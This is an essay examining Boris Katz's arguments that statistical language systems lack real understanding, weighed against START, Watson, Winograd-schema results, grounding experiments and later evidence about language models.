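# Boris Katz's criticism of claims that AI systems understand language

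## Katz's work on START and his judgments of Watson and Siri

Boris Katz, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent more than four decades trying to get computers to use human language. He heads the InfoLab group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and created START, a program that answers questions typed in ordinary English. His interest goes back to Moscow in the 1960s, where he programmed a mainframe to solve mathematics problems and then to write poetry (Knight, 2019, *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed*). Accounts of when he began START differ. *A Natural Language Interface for Mobile Devices* (Katz, Borchardt and colleagues, 2018) puts it in the late 1970s, *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) in the early 1980s, and MIT Technology Review's *Social Intelligence* (2012)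 in 1985. According to MIT CSAIL's *Boris Katz*, reporters covering Voyager 2's 1989 encounter with Neptune could put questions to START, which in 1993 became the first question-answering system on the Web.

Katz has criticised his own field, including some products that drew on his ideas. He argues that picking up statistical patterns in text is not enough for a system to understand it. He also argues that people learn language together with what they see and touch, and that machines may have to do the same. His third claim is that high scores on standard tests make systems look more capable than they are in the world.

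Most language software now learns from data. In this process, called training, engineers give a program many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples better. A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it can write whole passages by predicting repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as a thousand questions with known answers, that researchers use to score and compare systems.

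"There's definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand, the researcher Keyon Vafa said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). The word "understanding" can refer to a measurable ability, such as answering a question correctly however the user phrases it, or to an inner grasp of meaning, which a test score cannot directly establish. Katz uses it in both senses.

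### How START answers a question

START stands for SynTactic Analysis using Reversible Transformations, according to MIT CSAIL's *How START works*. People give the program knowledge as English sentences. START converts those sentences and the user's questions into the same format so that it can compare the two.

In a 2015 lecture that MIT OpenCourseWare published, Katz went through the steps. START first parses a sentence, which means working out its grammatical structure, the kind of tree diagram that some people learn to draw at school. Parse trees are awkward to store and to search, so START rewrites them as ternary expressions: triples made of a subject, a relation and an object. Katz's example was a sentence about someone who picks up a yellow lemon and puts it in a bowl that stands on a table. It comes out roughly like this:

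- person – pick up – lemon
- person – place – lemon
- (that act of placing) – in – bowl
- bowl – on – table
- lemon – is – yellow

One triple can contain another, as with the act of placing here. Index numbers distinguish two people in the same scene, and further triples record tense, articles and fixed facts about words, such as that "Tom" is a proper name. START's generator can also turn triples back into sentences. If a program adds a few relations to the lemon triples, for example, the generator can produce a question about whether the person will pick the lemon up again soon.

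To answer a question, START turns it into triples and looks for stored triples that match. Suppose that START has stored a sentence about Tom Sawyer's aunt sitting by an open window, and a user asks whether anyone was sitting by an open window. "Sit" and "window" match exactly, but "anyone" has to match "aunt". The program also has synonyms and one-way relations between words. For example, someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, but someone who bought a vehicle may have bought a truck.

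Differences in sentence structure cause more trouble than differences in vocabulary. "The patient surprised the doctor with his fast recovery" means the same as "The patient's fast recovery surprised the doctor", but the two sentences have very different parse trees and so produce different triples. Linguists call this a syntactic alternation. The verb "load" has a different alternation, since a crane can load a ship with containers or load containers onto a ship. The patterns are not interchangeable, because applying the "surprise" pattern to "load" gives "The crane's containers loaded the ship", which is nonsense.

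Katz told the audience that nobody has to write rules verb by verb, because verbs with similar meanings share their alternations. About 300 verbs of emotional reaction, among them "confuse", "anger", "disappoint" and "impress", behave as "surprise" does, so one rule covers them all. In the version that Katz and colleagues give, if a subject surprises someone with something, then that thing surprises the person and is related to the subject. After reading that Greece surprised the European Union with its actions, START can use this rule to answer the question "Which country's actions surprised the European Union?" Katz was not against learning from data as such, since he added in the lecture that a program could perhaps work out the verb classes by itself from a large body of text, and that children presumably learn them in some such way.

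Much of what people want to know is in tables, maps and web pages that START cannot parse as sentences. Katz therefore introduced annotations, which are English phrases that describe a piece of content. If someone labels a passage on the Martian atmosphere "clouds on Mars", START parses the label and returns the passage when a question matches it. Annotations can also contain blanks, so the pattern "number people live in city" covers an entire table of city populations and matches differently worded questions, such as "How many people reside in Chicago?" and "Are there many people living in Boston?"

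A companion program called Omnibase looks up the information. It treats a source as a collection of objects, each with properties that have values. For example, France is an object, population is a property, and the figure is the value. When asked whether Russia borders Moldova, START retrieves the list of Moldova's neighbours, checks it for Russia and answers no. Katz compared this with a search engine, which returned 24 million results for the same question. He said none of them really answered it.

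His most elaborate example was "Who is the president of the fourth largest country married to?" No stored annotation matches the whole question, so START uses its grammar to break the question up:

1. Which is the fourth largest country? The lookup gives China.
2. Who is the president of China? The lookup gives a name.
3. Who is that person married to? This is now a simple request for one property of one object.

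*Syntactic Decomposition for Complex Question Answering* (Katz, Felshin and Borchardt, 2006) uses the question "Who was the third Republican president?" to show why the order in which a system resolves the parts of a question matters. The system has to list the Republican presidents first and then take the third. If it starts with the third president and checks his party, it answers a different question. Grammar usually indicates which part to resolve first, and START's record of what its sources contain indicates which parts it can resolve.

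These examples imply a working standard under which a system understands a question if it can identify the parts, determine how they depend on each other and return what the user asked for. Katz described the test in these terms, saying that the machine's reply or action will "indicate that it understood". Katz and colleagues add that when START matches a question to an annotation, it also selects one interpretation of the question. Meeting this standard is a measurable ability that does not require an inner grasp of meaning. It also leaves a good deal to the people who prepare the data. The answer "China" is based on area, whereas the fourth largest country by population is Indonesia, and parsing cannot decide between the two.

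### Watson

In February 2011 Watson, a computer system built by IBM, beat the two most successful contestants in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Katz had been in contact with the IBM team from the start. He and an IBM group had both taken part in a question-answering programme that the US National Security Agency launched in 2003. Katz told Hardesty that by the middle of the programme, "pretty much everything that is used in Watson was already invented."

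In the 2015 lecture Katz listed four ideas that Watson took from START: ternary expressions, annotations, the object-property-value model and the splitting of complex questions. Watson used them when a clue had fairly simple grammar and a suitable structured source existed. The answer to one clue was the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. Watson could find the four countries, compare their latitudes and arrive at North Korea, much as START would have done.

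Many clues were different. To answer "envelope" to the clue "To push one of these paper products is to stretch established limits", a player needs to recognise the idiom. For such clues, Watson relied on statistical machine learning. The show's producers did not allow it to connect to the Web, so IBM had stored a huge collection of encyclopedias, newspapers and databases. Watson searched this collection for tens of thousands of documents that roughly fitted the clue, extracted candidate answers, scored them against further evidence and estimated how likely each was to be correct before it risked any money. This took two hours on a single processor and three seconds on several thousand processor cores.

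Katz called Watson a great piece of engineering and credited it with reviving public interest in AI and attracting talented people to the field. He told Hardesty that the IBM researchers had carried out known techniques "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did", and he singled out Watson's weighing of thousands of candidate answers as the most important part of the design.

Katz also collected Watson's mistakes. One clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer is Chicago, with O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered Toronto. According to Katz, Watson had learned statistically that a clue's category might not matter much, it had found that a Toronto team plays in an American baseball league, and one of Toronto's airports is named for a World War I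 hero. The other error came before the contest. The clue said that in the late 40s a mother wrote to an artist that his picture "number nine" looked like her son's finger paintings. Watson did not recognize that "late 40s" meant the 1940s, found "number nine" in documents connected with Rembrandt, and answered Rembrandt instead of Jackson Pollock.

The two blunders are better evidence of how Watson worked than of how often it went wrong, since they were picked from a larger collection and Katz acknowledged that it did an amazing job on many more questions. A person would treat the heading "U.S. Cities" as a condition that the answer has to meet, but Watson treated it as one more clue, with a low weight, which other clues could override.

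Katz concluded that Watson's success "didn't bring us even an inch closer to understanding human intelligence." This judgment is about science and is compatible with his praise of the engineering, because a machine could answer every clue correctly and still reveal nothing about how people do it. But the judgment also applies to the parts of Watson that came from START.

### StartMobile and Siri

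In 2006 Katz's group demonstrated StartMobile, a phone assistant that let people use START from an ordinary mobile phone. Nokia, then a giant of the phone industry, funded the work. A user could type "Remind my mother to take her medicine at 3pm", and the reminder would appear on the mother's phone. To answer "How do I get from here to Frederica's house?", the system had to get the user's location from satellite positioning, find Frederica in the contact list and fetch directions from a map service. According to Katz, Nokia wanted all of START to run on the phone itself, but it was too large, and a senior vice president laughed at the suggestion that Apple's new iPhone was a threat.

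MIT CSAIL's biography describes the group's technology as "a major inspiration" for Siri, the voice assistant that Apple built into the iPhone in 2011. MIT Technology Review also calls the two concepts remarkably similar, but it traces Siri to a military-funded project that the research institute SRI International led from 2003, three years before the StartMobile demonstration.

When Siri was new, Katz told the American broadcaster NPR that it and Watson were useful and fun, but that systems that really think like humans were still years away, according to a summary by MIT CSAIL. In 2012, though he had not examined Siri's code, he suspected that it did little to work out how the words of a request combine into a meaning, and that it often just picked out a few keywords and matched them to prepared responses. "They taught it a few things, and the system expects those things," he told MIT Technology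 Review. He said of Siri's jokes that there was "nothing wrong with having gimmicks", but he would have liked a system that could analyse deeply what a user said. He explained that a simple conversation between two people can draw on everything they have lived through.

After trying Siri a little longer, Katz said he admired entrepreneurs who could turn computer science into something ordinary people use every day: "I wish I knew how people do that."

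### START by the same standard

One objection to Katz's remark about Siri is that it also applies to START. START handles far more ways of phrasing a request than a keyword matcher does, but it too depends on what people have taught it. It can't answer a question that no annotation or database covers, however well it parses the question.

Katz and colleagues concede most of this. They describe START and StartMobile as largely based on rules that take human effort, and they write that comprehensive coverage is difficult without some automation. They say commercial assistants combine techniques like START's with large-scale machine learning, a kinder description of Siri than the one Katz gave in 2012. The combination covers more topics and handles badly formed requests better, but it is somewhat less precise, meaning that a smaller share of the answers it returns are appropriate. By the time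 they wrote this, Katz's group had also begun to mix the methods. It collected more than 15,000 questions from the public and used them to train a model that can connect "Where did Einstein study?" with the entry for "alma mater" in a Wikipedia table.

Katz did not present START as the solution. In the 2015 lecture, after some sceptical remarks about machine vision, he said that he was not making them "because we have a dramatically better solution. Not at all." He said that real understanding of images and of language was extraordinarily hard and that researchers needed patience. This is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, because a critic can be right about a flaw without having the remedy. But it also means that START is weak evidence that hand-written rules would have led further than statistics did.

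Whatever its coverage, START has the advantage that its triples show how it interpreted a question, so a person can find where an answer went wrong. Katz complained in the same lecture that learning systems sometimes give good results and "you have no idea why".

The objection also shows that "understanding" is used in two senses. Katz credited START with "the ability to understand language", by which he meant the measurable ability to take a question apart and answer it. When he said that IBM had not built a machine that thinks like us, he was applying a standard much closer to a human mind, and neither START nor Watson meets it.

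Katz's known public comments on language technology run from 2011 to 2019, and the only large language model they discuss is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. In MIT News' *Giving robots social skills*, from November 2021, he spoke about robots that need to learn when to help people, and did not mention language models. No statement by him on ChatGPT or later models seems to have surfaced in English or Russian, although recordings of talks may contain one. He was still at InfoLab in August 2026, when *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain* (Woods, 2026) described how the group uses neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, to study how the brain processes speech. The opinions on language models in that article are from Woods and Christopher Wang, a doctoral student in the group.

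## The claim that statistical systems find patterns without understanding

Katz explained most fully why he distrusts statistical methods in the March 2019 interview with Knight, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. He was proud that everybody now carries something his group helped to create, but almost embarrassed that Siri and its rivals were "so incredibly stupid". He said machine learning had brought dramatic progress, though some of it was inflated. In his view, all the ideas were 20 to 25 years old, and engineers had since done a great job of making them work.

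His argument has four steps:

1. People say the same things much of the time, so language is full of regularities, meaning patterns that recur often enough for a program to use them for prediction.
2. Statistical techniques such as machine learning and deep learning are very good at finding regularities.
3. A system that has captured the regularities will act as if it were intelligent. Katz's example was predictive text, which often knows what you are about to type but is "just counting words and numbers".
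4. Much of the current progress is therefore "fictitious".

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third holds for a phone keyboard, but a program that counts common phrases finds only the simplest of many kinds of regularity. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) compare how several generations of language models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A program that counted short word sequences in *Moby-Dick* continued with "gulped and gone, bleeds with keenest anguish". GPT-2 wrote "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are", which is grammatical, though its next sentence makes little sense. GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote passages that could pass for a person's.

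Katz found OpenAI's GPT-2 samples very impressive but was not sure "what they teach us". He said that training on 8 million web pages had ensured "local coherence", so that nearby stretches of text agreed in grammar and even in meaning.

Mahowald and colleagues would call this formal competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. They distinguish it from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people think. The two can be separated in people. Some patients with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect.

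The distinction supports Katz on one point, since a system could be fluent without being able to think. But Mahowald and colleagues warn against the reverse mistake of concluding that a system that thinks badly must be a bad model of language. Katz comes close to this mistake when he calls the progress fictitious. Some linguists had long held that statistical methods could not learn complex grammar, and by 2019 GPT-2 was writing grammatical English. That was real progress in formal competence. Functional competence was still patchy when Mahowald and colleagues wrote in April 2024.

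### A forecast and a judgment

Katz makes two claims in the interview without separating them. He forecasts that this technology "will not solve the problem of real understanding", and he says that what the systems do, predicting words, is different from understanding them. He could be right about one and wrong about the other. GPT-2 might have understood nothing while a later system built the same way understands language, or such systems might come to do everything a person can do with language and still have no inner grasp of it.

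Katz's forecast would be in doubt if a system built with these techniques could do what he said required understanding. He listed abilities that systems then lacked: common sense, intuitive physics, a grasp of other people's beliefs and intentions, and reasoning about cause and effect. The forecast still covers today's chatbots, even though developers train them on human ratings of their answers as well as on word prediction. Katz's target was "statistical techniques like machine learning and deep learning", which include training on ratings.

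The evidence that could count against this judgment depends on what "understanding" means. If it means a measurable ability, the judgment implies that a system will fail when the familiar pattern is missing or misleading, and researchers can test this by changing the pattern. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) describe a clear case in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. The language model BERT did almost as well as humans on a test of picking the statement that fitted an argument. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" were cues to the right statement. When they removed these cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

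The judgment is much harder to test as a claim about inner grasp. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a language model that can use the word "tickle" correctly but has never felt one. Some researchers conclude that saying such a system understands anything is a category mistake, a view that no test score could refute. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 51% of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

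### The book and the red box

Katz offered Knight one test. Suppose that a robot is helping you pack and you tell it that a book would not fit in the red box because it is too small. The robot should realize that "it" refers to the box, or to the book if you say "too big" instead. People work this out without noticing, but Katz said that doing so often takes a deep understanding of the world.

This is a Winograd schema, a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a challenge made up of such pairs in 2010, and his best-known example is nearly identical to Katz's, with a trophy that doesn't fit in a brown suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) set out the rules in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The answer must not be clear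 from word meanings alone, as it would be if the choice were between pregnant women and pregnant pills. It also must not be clear from simple word association, which rules out a sentence about a racecar that passes a school bus because it was "going so fast". Guessing gives a score of 50%, and people usually score between 90% and 96%.

When organizers ran the challenge as a competition in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems, most of them from books. Scores then rose quickly:

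| Date | System | Original test, 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | – |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% | – |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, trained on WinoGrande and other sets | – | 91.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 87.5% |

The original test was thus close to solved eight months after Katz's interview. WinoGrande is a harder replacement with about 44,000 problems. Crowd workers wrote the problems, and an algorithm filtered them to remove word associations. According to *WinoGrande* (2019), people scored 94%, and the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives GPT-3's score as 70.2% with no examples in the prompt and 77.7% with a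 few. About a year later, UNICORN came within three points of the human score.

That leaves little room for improvement. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated the test into Estonian for *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* and found that 89 of its 1,767 English items were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Once scores reach the mid-90s, further gains may reflect little more than agreement with the faulty labels.

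Researchers disagree about what these scores show. One worry is that the models' training data included the test items. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a widely used collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original items. Articles on AI have cited the trophy and suitcase example hundreds of times, so a model that solves Katz's example may be reproducing a well-known answer with new nouns.

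Some test sentences can also be solved by word association. Kocijan and colleagues report that simple statistics are enough for 37 of the 273 original sentences. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. WinoGrande's filter didn't catch every such item. One that remains asks whether the person with bipolar disorder or the person with anxiety "had terrible nerves".

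In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how much such cues matter. They deleted both candidate nouns, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which people could only answer by guessing. A RoBERTa model still got 60.7%. When they gave credit only for solving both sentences of a pair, its score on the original test fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. But without prior training on pronoun problems, the models tested did no better than chance, which suggests that the skill came from practice on the task.

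GPT-3 doesn't fit that explanation, because it scored 88.3% without such practice. Elazar and colleagues reply that its training text included some of the questions.

Later studies changed the wording of the sentences. *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo did significantly worse on items whose nouns suggest the wrong answer, and it attributes the gap to memorization of the original test. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased WinoGrande items so that the missing word came last. The largest Llama 2 model dropped from 78% to 70%, and every other model they tested also did worse. They found that memorization explained very little of the drop. The two findings are compatible because the original test has been widely available online for years, unlike most of WinoGrande. The drop on paraphrases is hard to interpret, though, because Gevers and colleagues had to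 change how they scored the answers, and the models were fairly old.

Several of the challenge's creators have concluded that it failed as a test of common sense. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the creators, write that they were wrong to assume a machine must solve the problem the way people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the creators in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding.

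If passing the test shows understanding, Katz's forecast failed on his own example within a year. If it doesn't, he was wrong about what the example requires, although the result then illustrates his broader point that a system can look intelligent by exploiting regularities. The second reading seems closer to the truth for the systems of 2019. But anyone can say the same about the next test that a machine passes, so one also has to look at how systems arrive at their answers.

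### What the models had learned

Two studies from 2025, both with authors at MIT, tested this claim and found much that supports Katz. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models tie grammatical patterns to topics. They found that a model could correctly answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

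To study the effect in a controlled setting, the researchers gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern and trained versions of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on these sentences. The largest version got 94% right when a fact came in its usual pattern and 40% when it came in a pattern from another subject. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, which showed that it had learned to rely mostly on the sentence's pattern rather than its meaning.

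Katz's judgment predicts this failure, but the experiment is better evidence that models can acquire the habit than of how often they do, because the researchers had built the link between pattern and topic into the training data. Random words in the right pattern usually broke the habit, with only 13% of answers matching, so the Paris example is extreme. Results on ordinary data were mixed. When the pattern came from elsewhere, a smaller OLMo 2 model fell from 85% to 48% at judging the mood of short messages. The much larger Llama 4 Maverick slipped only from 84% to 81% at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

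In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

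F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. If the network had learned Newton's law from the orbits, the search should have found it. Instead, the search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

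They also gave three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of a planet's positions with a few of the forces filled in, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. This test is weaker evidence because it covered only five solar systems and they did not tell the models that the numbers were forces.

Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that he had found something similar with street directions. A model trained on routes through Manhattan gave correct directions 99% of the time, but its answers implied a map with nonexistent roads and diagonal shortcuts across the city's grid.

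Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as a small set of causal ideas that explains a great deal, and they too use Newton's account of the planets as their example. The orbit network had no such ideas, but neither did Johannes Kepler, who worked out the shapes of the orbits decades before Newton explained them. Few people would say that Kepler understood nothing about planets. The study shows that excellent prediction is possible without the deeper theory, which is much of what Katz claimed, but it doesn't show that a predictor learns nothing beyond surface patterns.

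### Evidence that models do more than repeat

The same study contains some evidence against Katz. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game, and then trained them on new tasks, such as identifying which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Predicting moves had taught it something useful about the board, though further tests suggested that it mainly tracked which moves were legal.

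Other researchers have trained simple programs, called probes, to read the state of the board from such a network's internal numbers. Related work has looked for representations of colour, space and time in language models. A successful probe is evidence that the network has formed some representation of what the words or moves are about, but Vafa and colleagues caution that a probe cannot show whether the network uses that representation.

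Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, draws a stronger conclusion. In an interview from around spring 2023, Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, he said there was a lot of evidence that language models form a mapping from words to concepts that people would recognize, and that this put them "on the road to true understanding". He was replying to an article co-written by Noam Chomsky. He argued that even if machines learn language differently from people, nobody has shown that they could not reach the same result. That is also a fair reply to Katz's forecast, though Potts didn't describe the experiments behind his confidence.

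Vafa himself gives an example that repetition doesn't explain. If you ask a language model in what order to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, it answers correctly, even though the question was presumably not in its training data. This is a small piece of the intuitive physics that Katz said was out of reach.

A much larger example has since come from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent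 checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer, as reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Katz's argument starts from the fact that people keep saying the same things, but mathematicians had failed to find this proof in the 167 years since 1859. Text that merely resembled a proof would also have failed Lean's check. It is true that Claude combined patterns from a vast amount of mathematical writing, that Alpöge guided the approach, and that Lean certifies the proof without showing how anyone arrived at it. But if "finding regularities" includes discovering such a proof, it is no longer a reason to call the progress fictitious.

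The proof is strongest as evidence against the forecast, which Katz extended to "real intelligence" as well as language. It is weaker evidence about functional competence in ordinary conversation, where a listener has to work out what a particular person wants, and it does not settle whether Claude has any inner grasp of what a prime number is. Mitchell and Krakauer had considered such a case in 2023. They asked whether statistical correlations that came to produce abilities equivalent to human understanding should still be called "spurious", or whether it would be better to speak of a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

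## The claim that language must be learned together with perception

By 2019, developers usually trained their models on many millions of sentences. Katz objected to this too, telling Knight that a human brain could not learn a language that way. "We don't leave our babies with an encyclopedia in the crib," he said. In his account, babies first touch things, then start to see objects and events, and eventually hear people talk about them. That order is oversimplified, since babies hear speech even before birth, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

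The overlap between the senses matters because each fills gaps left by the others. A child who hears "cup" while holding one can feel its shape, see its colour and watch someone drink from it. Katz wondered whether researchers who studied language, vision and touch separately had "made the problem harder rather than easier". Grounding is the researchers' term for the connection between words and what they describe, through sight, touch or action.

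Even if babies must learn language together with perception, a separate argument is needed to show that machines must too. A language model can be trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so it may be able to learn in a way that no child could.

Katz's argument could support any of three conclusions:

- **Competence:** a machine cannot use language well unless it has learned to connect words with perception.
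- **Efficiency:** a machine that also perceives the world needs less language to learn from.
- **Meaning:** without a connection to perception, words mean nothing to a machine, however well it uses them.

Katz did not separate claims about efficiency from claims about meaning. His worry about making the problem harder concerns efficiency, but his remark that complementary input "makes the magic of understanding happen" sounds more like a claim about meaning.

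### A parser that learned from captioned videos

Katz's group had already tried to build a system that learns more like a child does. In *Grounding language acquisition by training semantic parsers using captioned videos* (2018), Ross, Barbu and colleagues, including Katz, trained a program to work out the meaning of sentences by watching short clips. Such programs usually learn from sentences that people have labelled with the correct meaning, and this labelling is slow and expensive.

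The team collected 401 videos of people performing 15 actions, such as picking things up, with 20 kinds of object. Crowd workers described the videos, and the researchers kept 1,200 descriptions after removing remarks that no vision program could check, such as that an actor was lazy. They used 720 descriptions for training, 120 for tuning and 360 for testing.

The program writes meanings in a logical notation that resembles START's triples. "The woman is picking up an apple" becomes "x is a woman, x picks up y, y is an apple". It learns in four steps:

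1. The parser receives a clip and its caption, without being told which words refer to what.
2. It proposes candidate meanings by trying out different grammatical roles and senses for each word and combining them under general rules of grammar.
3. For each candidate, a vision program called the Sentence Tracker looks for people and objects that fit. In the apple example, it has to find a woman and an apple whose movements over the clip match the action of picking up.
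4. The tracker estimates how likely the candidate is to be true of the clip, and the training procedure adjusts the parser to favour candidates that fit.

After training, the parser has to interpret new sentences without any video.

Many wrong meanings are also true of a clip. "There is an object" is true of nearly all of them, so the parser could pass the tracker's check by treating most words as empty. The researchers therefore penalized empty words and words that acquired a new sense for every video.

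They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the parser's answers that were right with the share of all sentences it got right. A perfect score is 1.

| What the parser learned from | Exactly right | At most one element wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct meanings supplied by people | about 0.84 | over 0.9 |
| Captioned videos | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Captioned videos, checking objects only | 0.05 | 0.37 |
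| Correct meanings assigned to the wrong sentences | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Ross and colleagues describe the video result as far beyond chance. That is fair if near misses count, but the lead over chance on exact answers is small. The parser did worse when the tracker checked only objects, which shows that it had also been learning from actions. Some of its mistakes came from the vision program, which could hardly distinguish carrying a shirt from wearing one, because in both cases the shirt moves with a person.

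Unlike a baby, the parser also started with ready-made detectors for people and objects, a list of the concepts that a meaning could contain, and 98 general dictionary entries. Its captions always described the clip, whereas people often talk about things that are not in front of them. The study did not test touch, the sense that Katz put first, because the parser learned only from captioned clips.

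Barbu told MIT News, in *Machines that learn language more like kids do*, that with vision "you don't need nearly as much data". The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not compare the parser with one that learned from the captions alone. It does show that a program can learn something from video about what sentences mean, without anyone labelling those meanings.

### Compositional networks

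Katz's group also worked with simulated worlds. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) used a test called gSCAN, in which a program moves around a six-by-six grid and follows commands such as "Pull a small green circle". Ruis, Andreas and colleagues designed gSCAN in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) to check whether a program can handle combinations missing from its training. For example, a program may learn about yellow things and about squares without getting a command that mentions a "yellow square".

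Kuo and colleagues' program builds a new network for every command. A parser works out the command's structure, and the program connects small networks, one for each word, in the way the parse connects the words. Each small network marks the relevant squares of the grid and passes this map on. In "Walk to a small yellow circle", the network for "circle" marks all the circles, "small" narrows these down to the small ones, and "yellow" picks out the target. The network for the main word then chooses the next action. "Small" and "large" share a network, which learns to mark opposite objects for the two words.

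The table gives the percentage of commands that each program carried out exactly. The graph network is a rival design by Gao and colleagues, also from 2020.

| Test | Standard network | Graph network | Compositional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of command as in training | 97.7 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| "Yellow square" is a new phrase | 55.0 | 99.1 | 94.9 |
| A red square is the target for the first time | 23.5 | 80.3 | 67.7 |
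| An object is "small" or "large" in a new context | 35.0 | 87.3 | 76.8 |
| The target lies in a new direction | 0.0 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| New pairing of verb and adverb | 22.7 | 33.6 | 21.0 |
| 18 or more steps, after training on at most 15 | under 1 | 1.4 | 53.7 |

The compositional networks did far better than the standard one on most new combinations, and they were the only ones that could handle long sequences. The graph network beat them on several other tests, though its results varied a lot between runs. None of the programs could reliably reach a target in a new direction.

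The best compositional scores also depended on a parser that Kuo and colleagues derived from the grammar that had generated the commands. With two ordinary parsers, accuracy on "yellow square" was 81% and 58%.

This is weak evidence for the argument from babies, because the standard network was given the same grid and still failed. The improvement came from building the structure of the sentence into the network. The result therefore supports grounding less than it supports the idea behind START, that a system has to work out how words combine.

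### Competence: text came first

Meanwhile, developers had great success training models on text alone. GPT-3, for example, wrote fluent prose, translated between languages and solved most pronoun problems like Katz's example of the book and the red box.

Developers mostly added images later. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that is now standard, in which developers train a connector between a vision network and a language model that are already trained. Developers have since added sound and the control of robots and software. This is roughly the reverse of the order in which Katz said babies learn.

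The claim about competence is therefore wrong for most of what people do with written language. A robot helping someone pack needs vision to find the red box, but that doesn't mean it needed vision to learn the language.

### Efficiency: 100 million words or trillions

Katz's comparison with babies is much stronger on the amount of data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large language models on trillions, more than 10,000 times as many. Several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

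So children have some advantage that text training lacks, but it may not be perception. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children are born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, points to what evolution gives infants before they start learning, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. His colleague Laura Schulz stresses that children choose what to look at, ask questions and interpret gestures.

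Since 2023, researchers have studied this gap through the BabyLM challenge, in which teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Candace Ross, who led the work on the video parser, is one of the organizers. A common test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and measures how often the model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. According to Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

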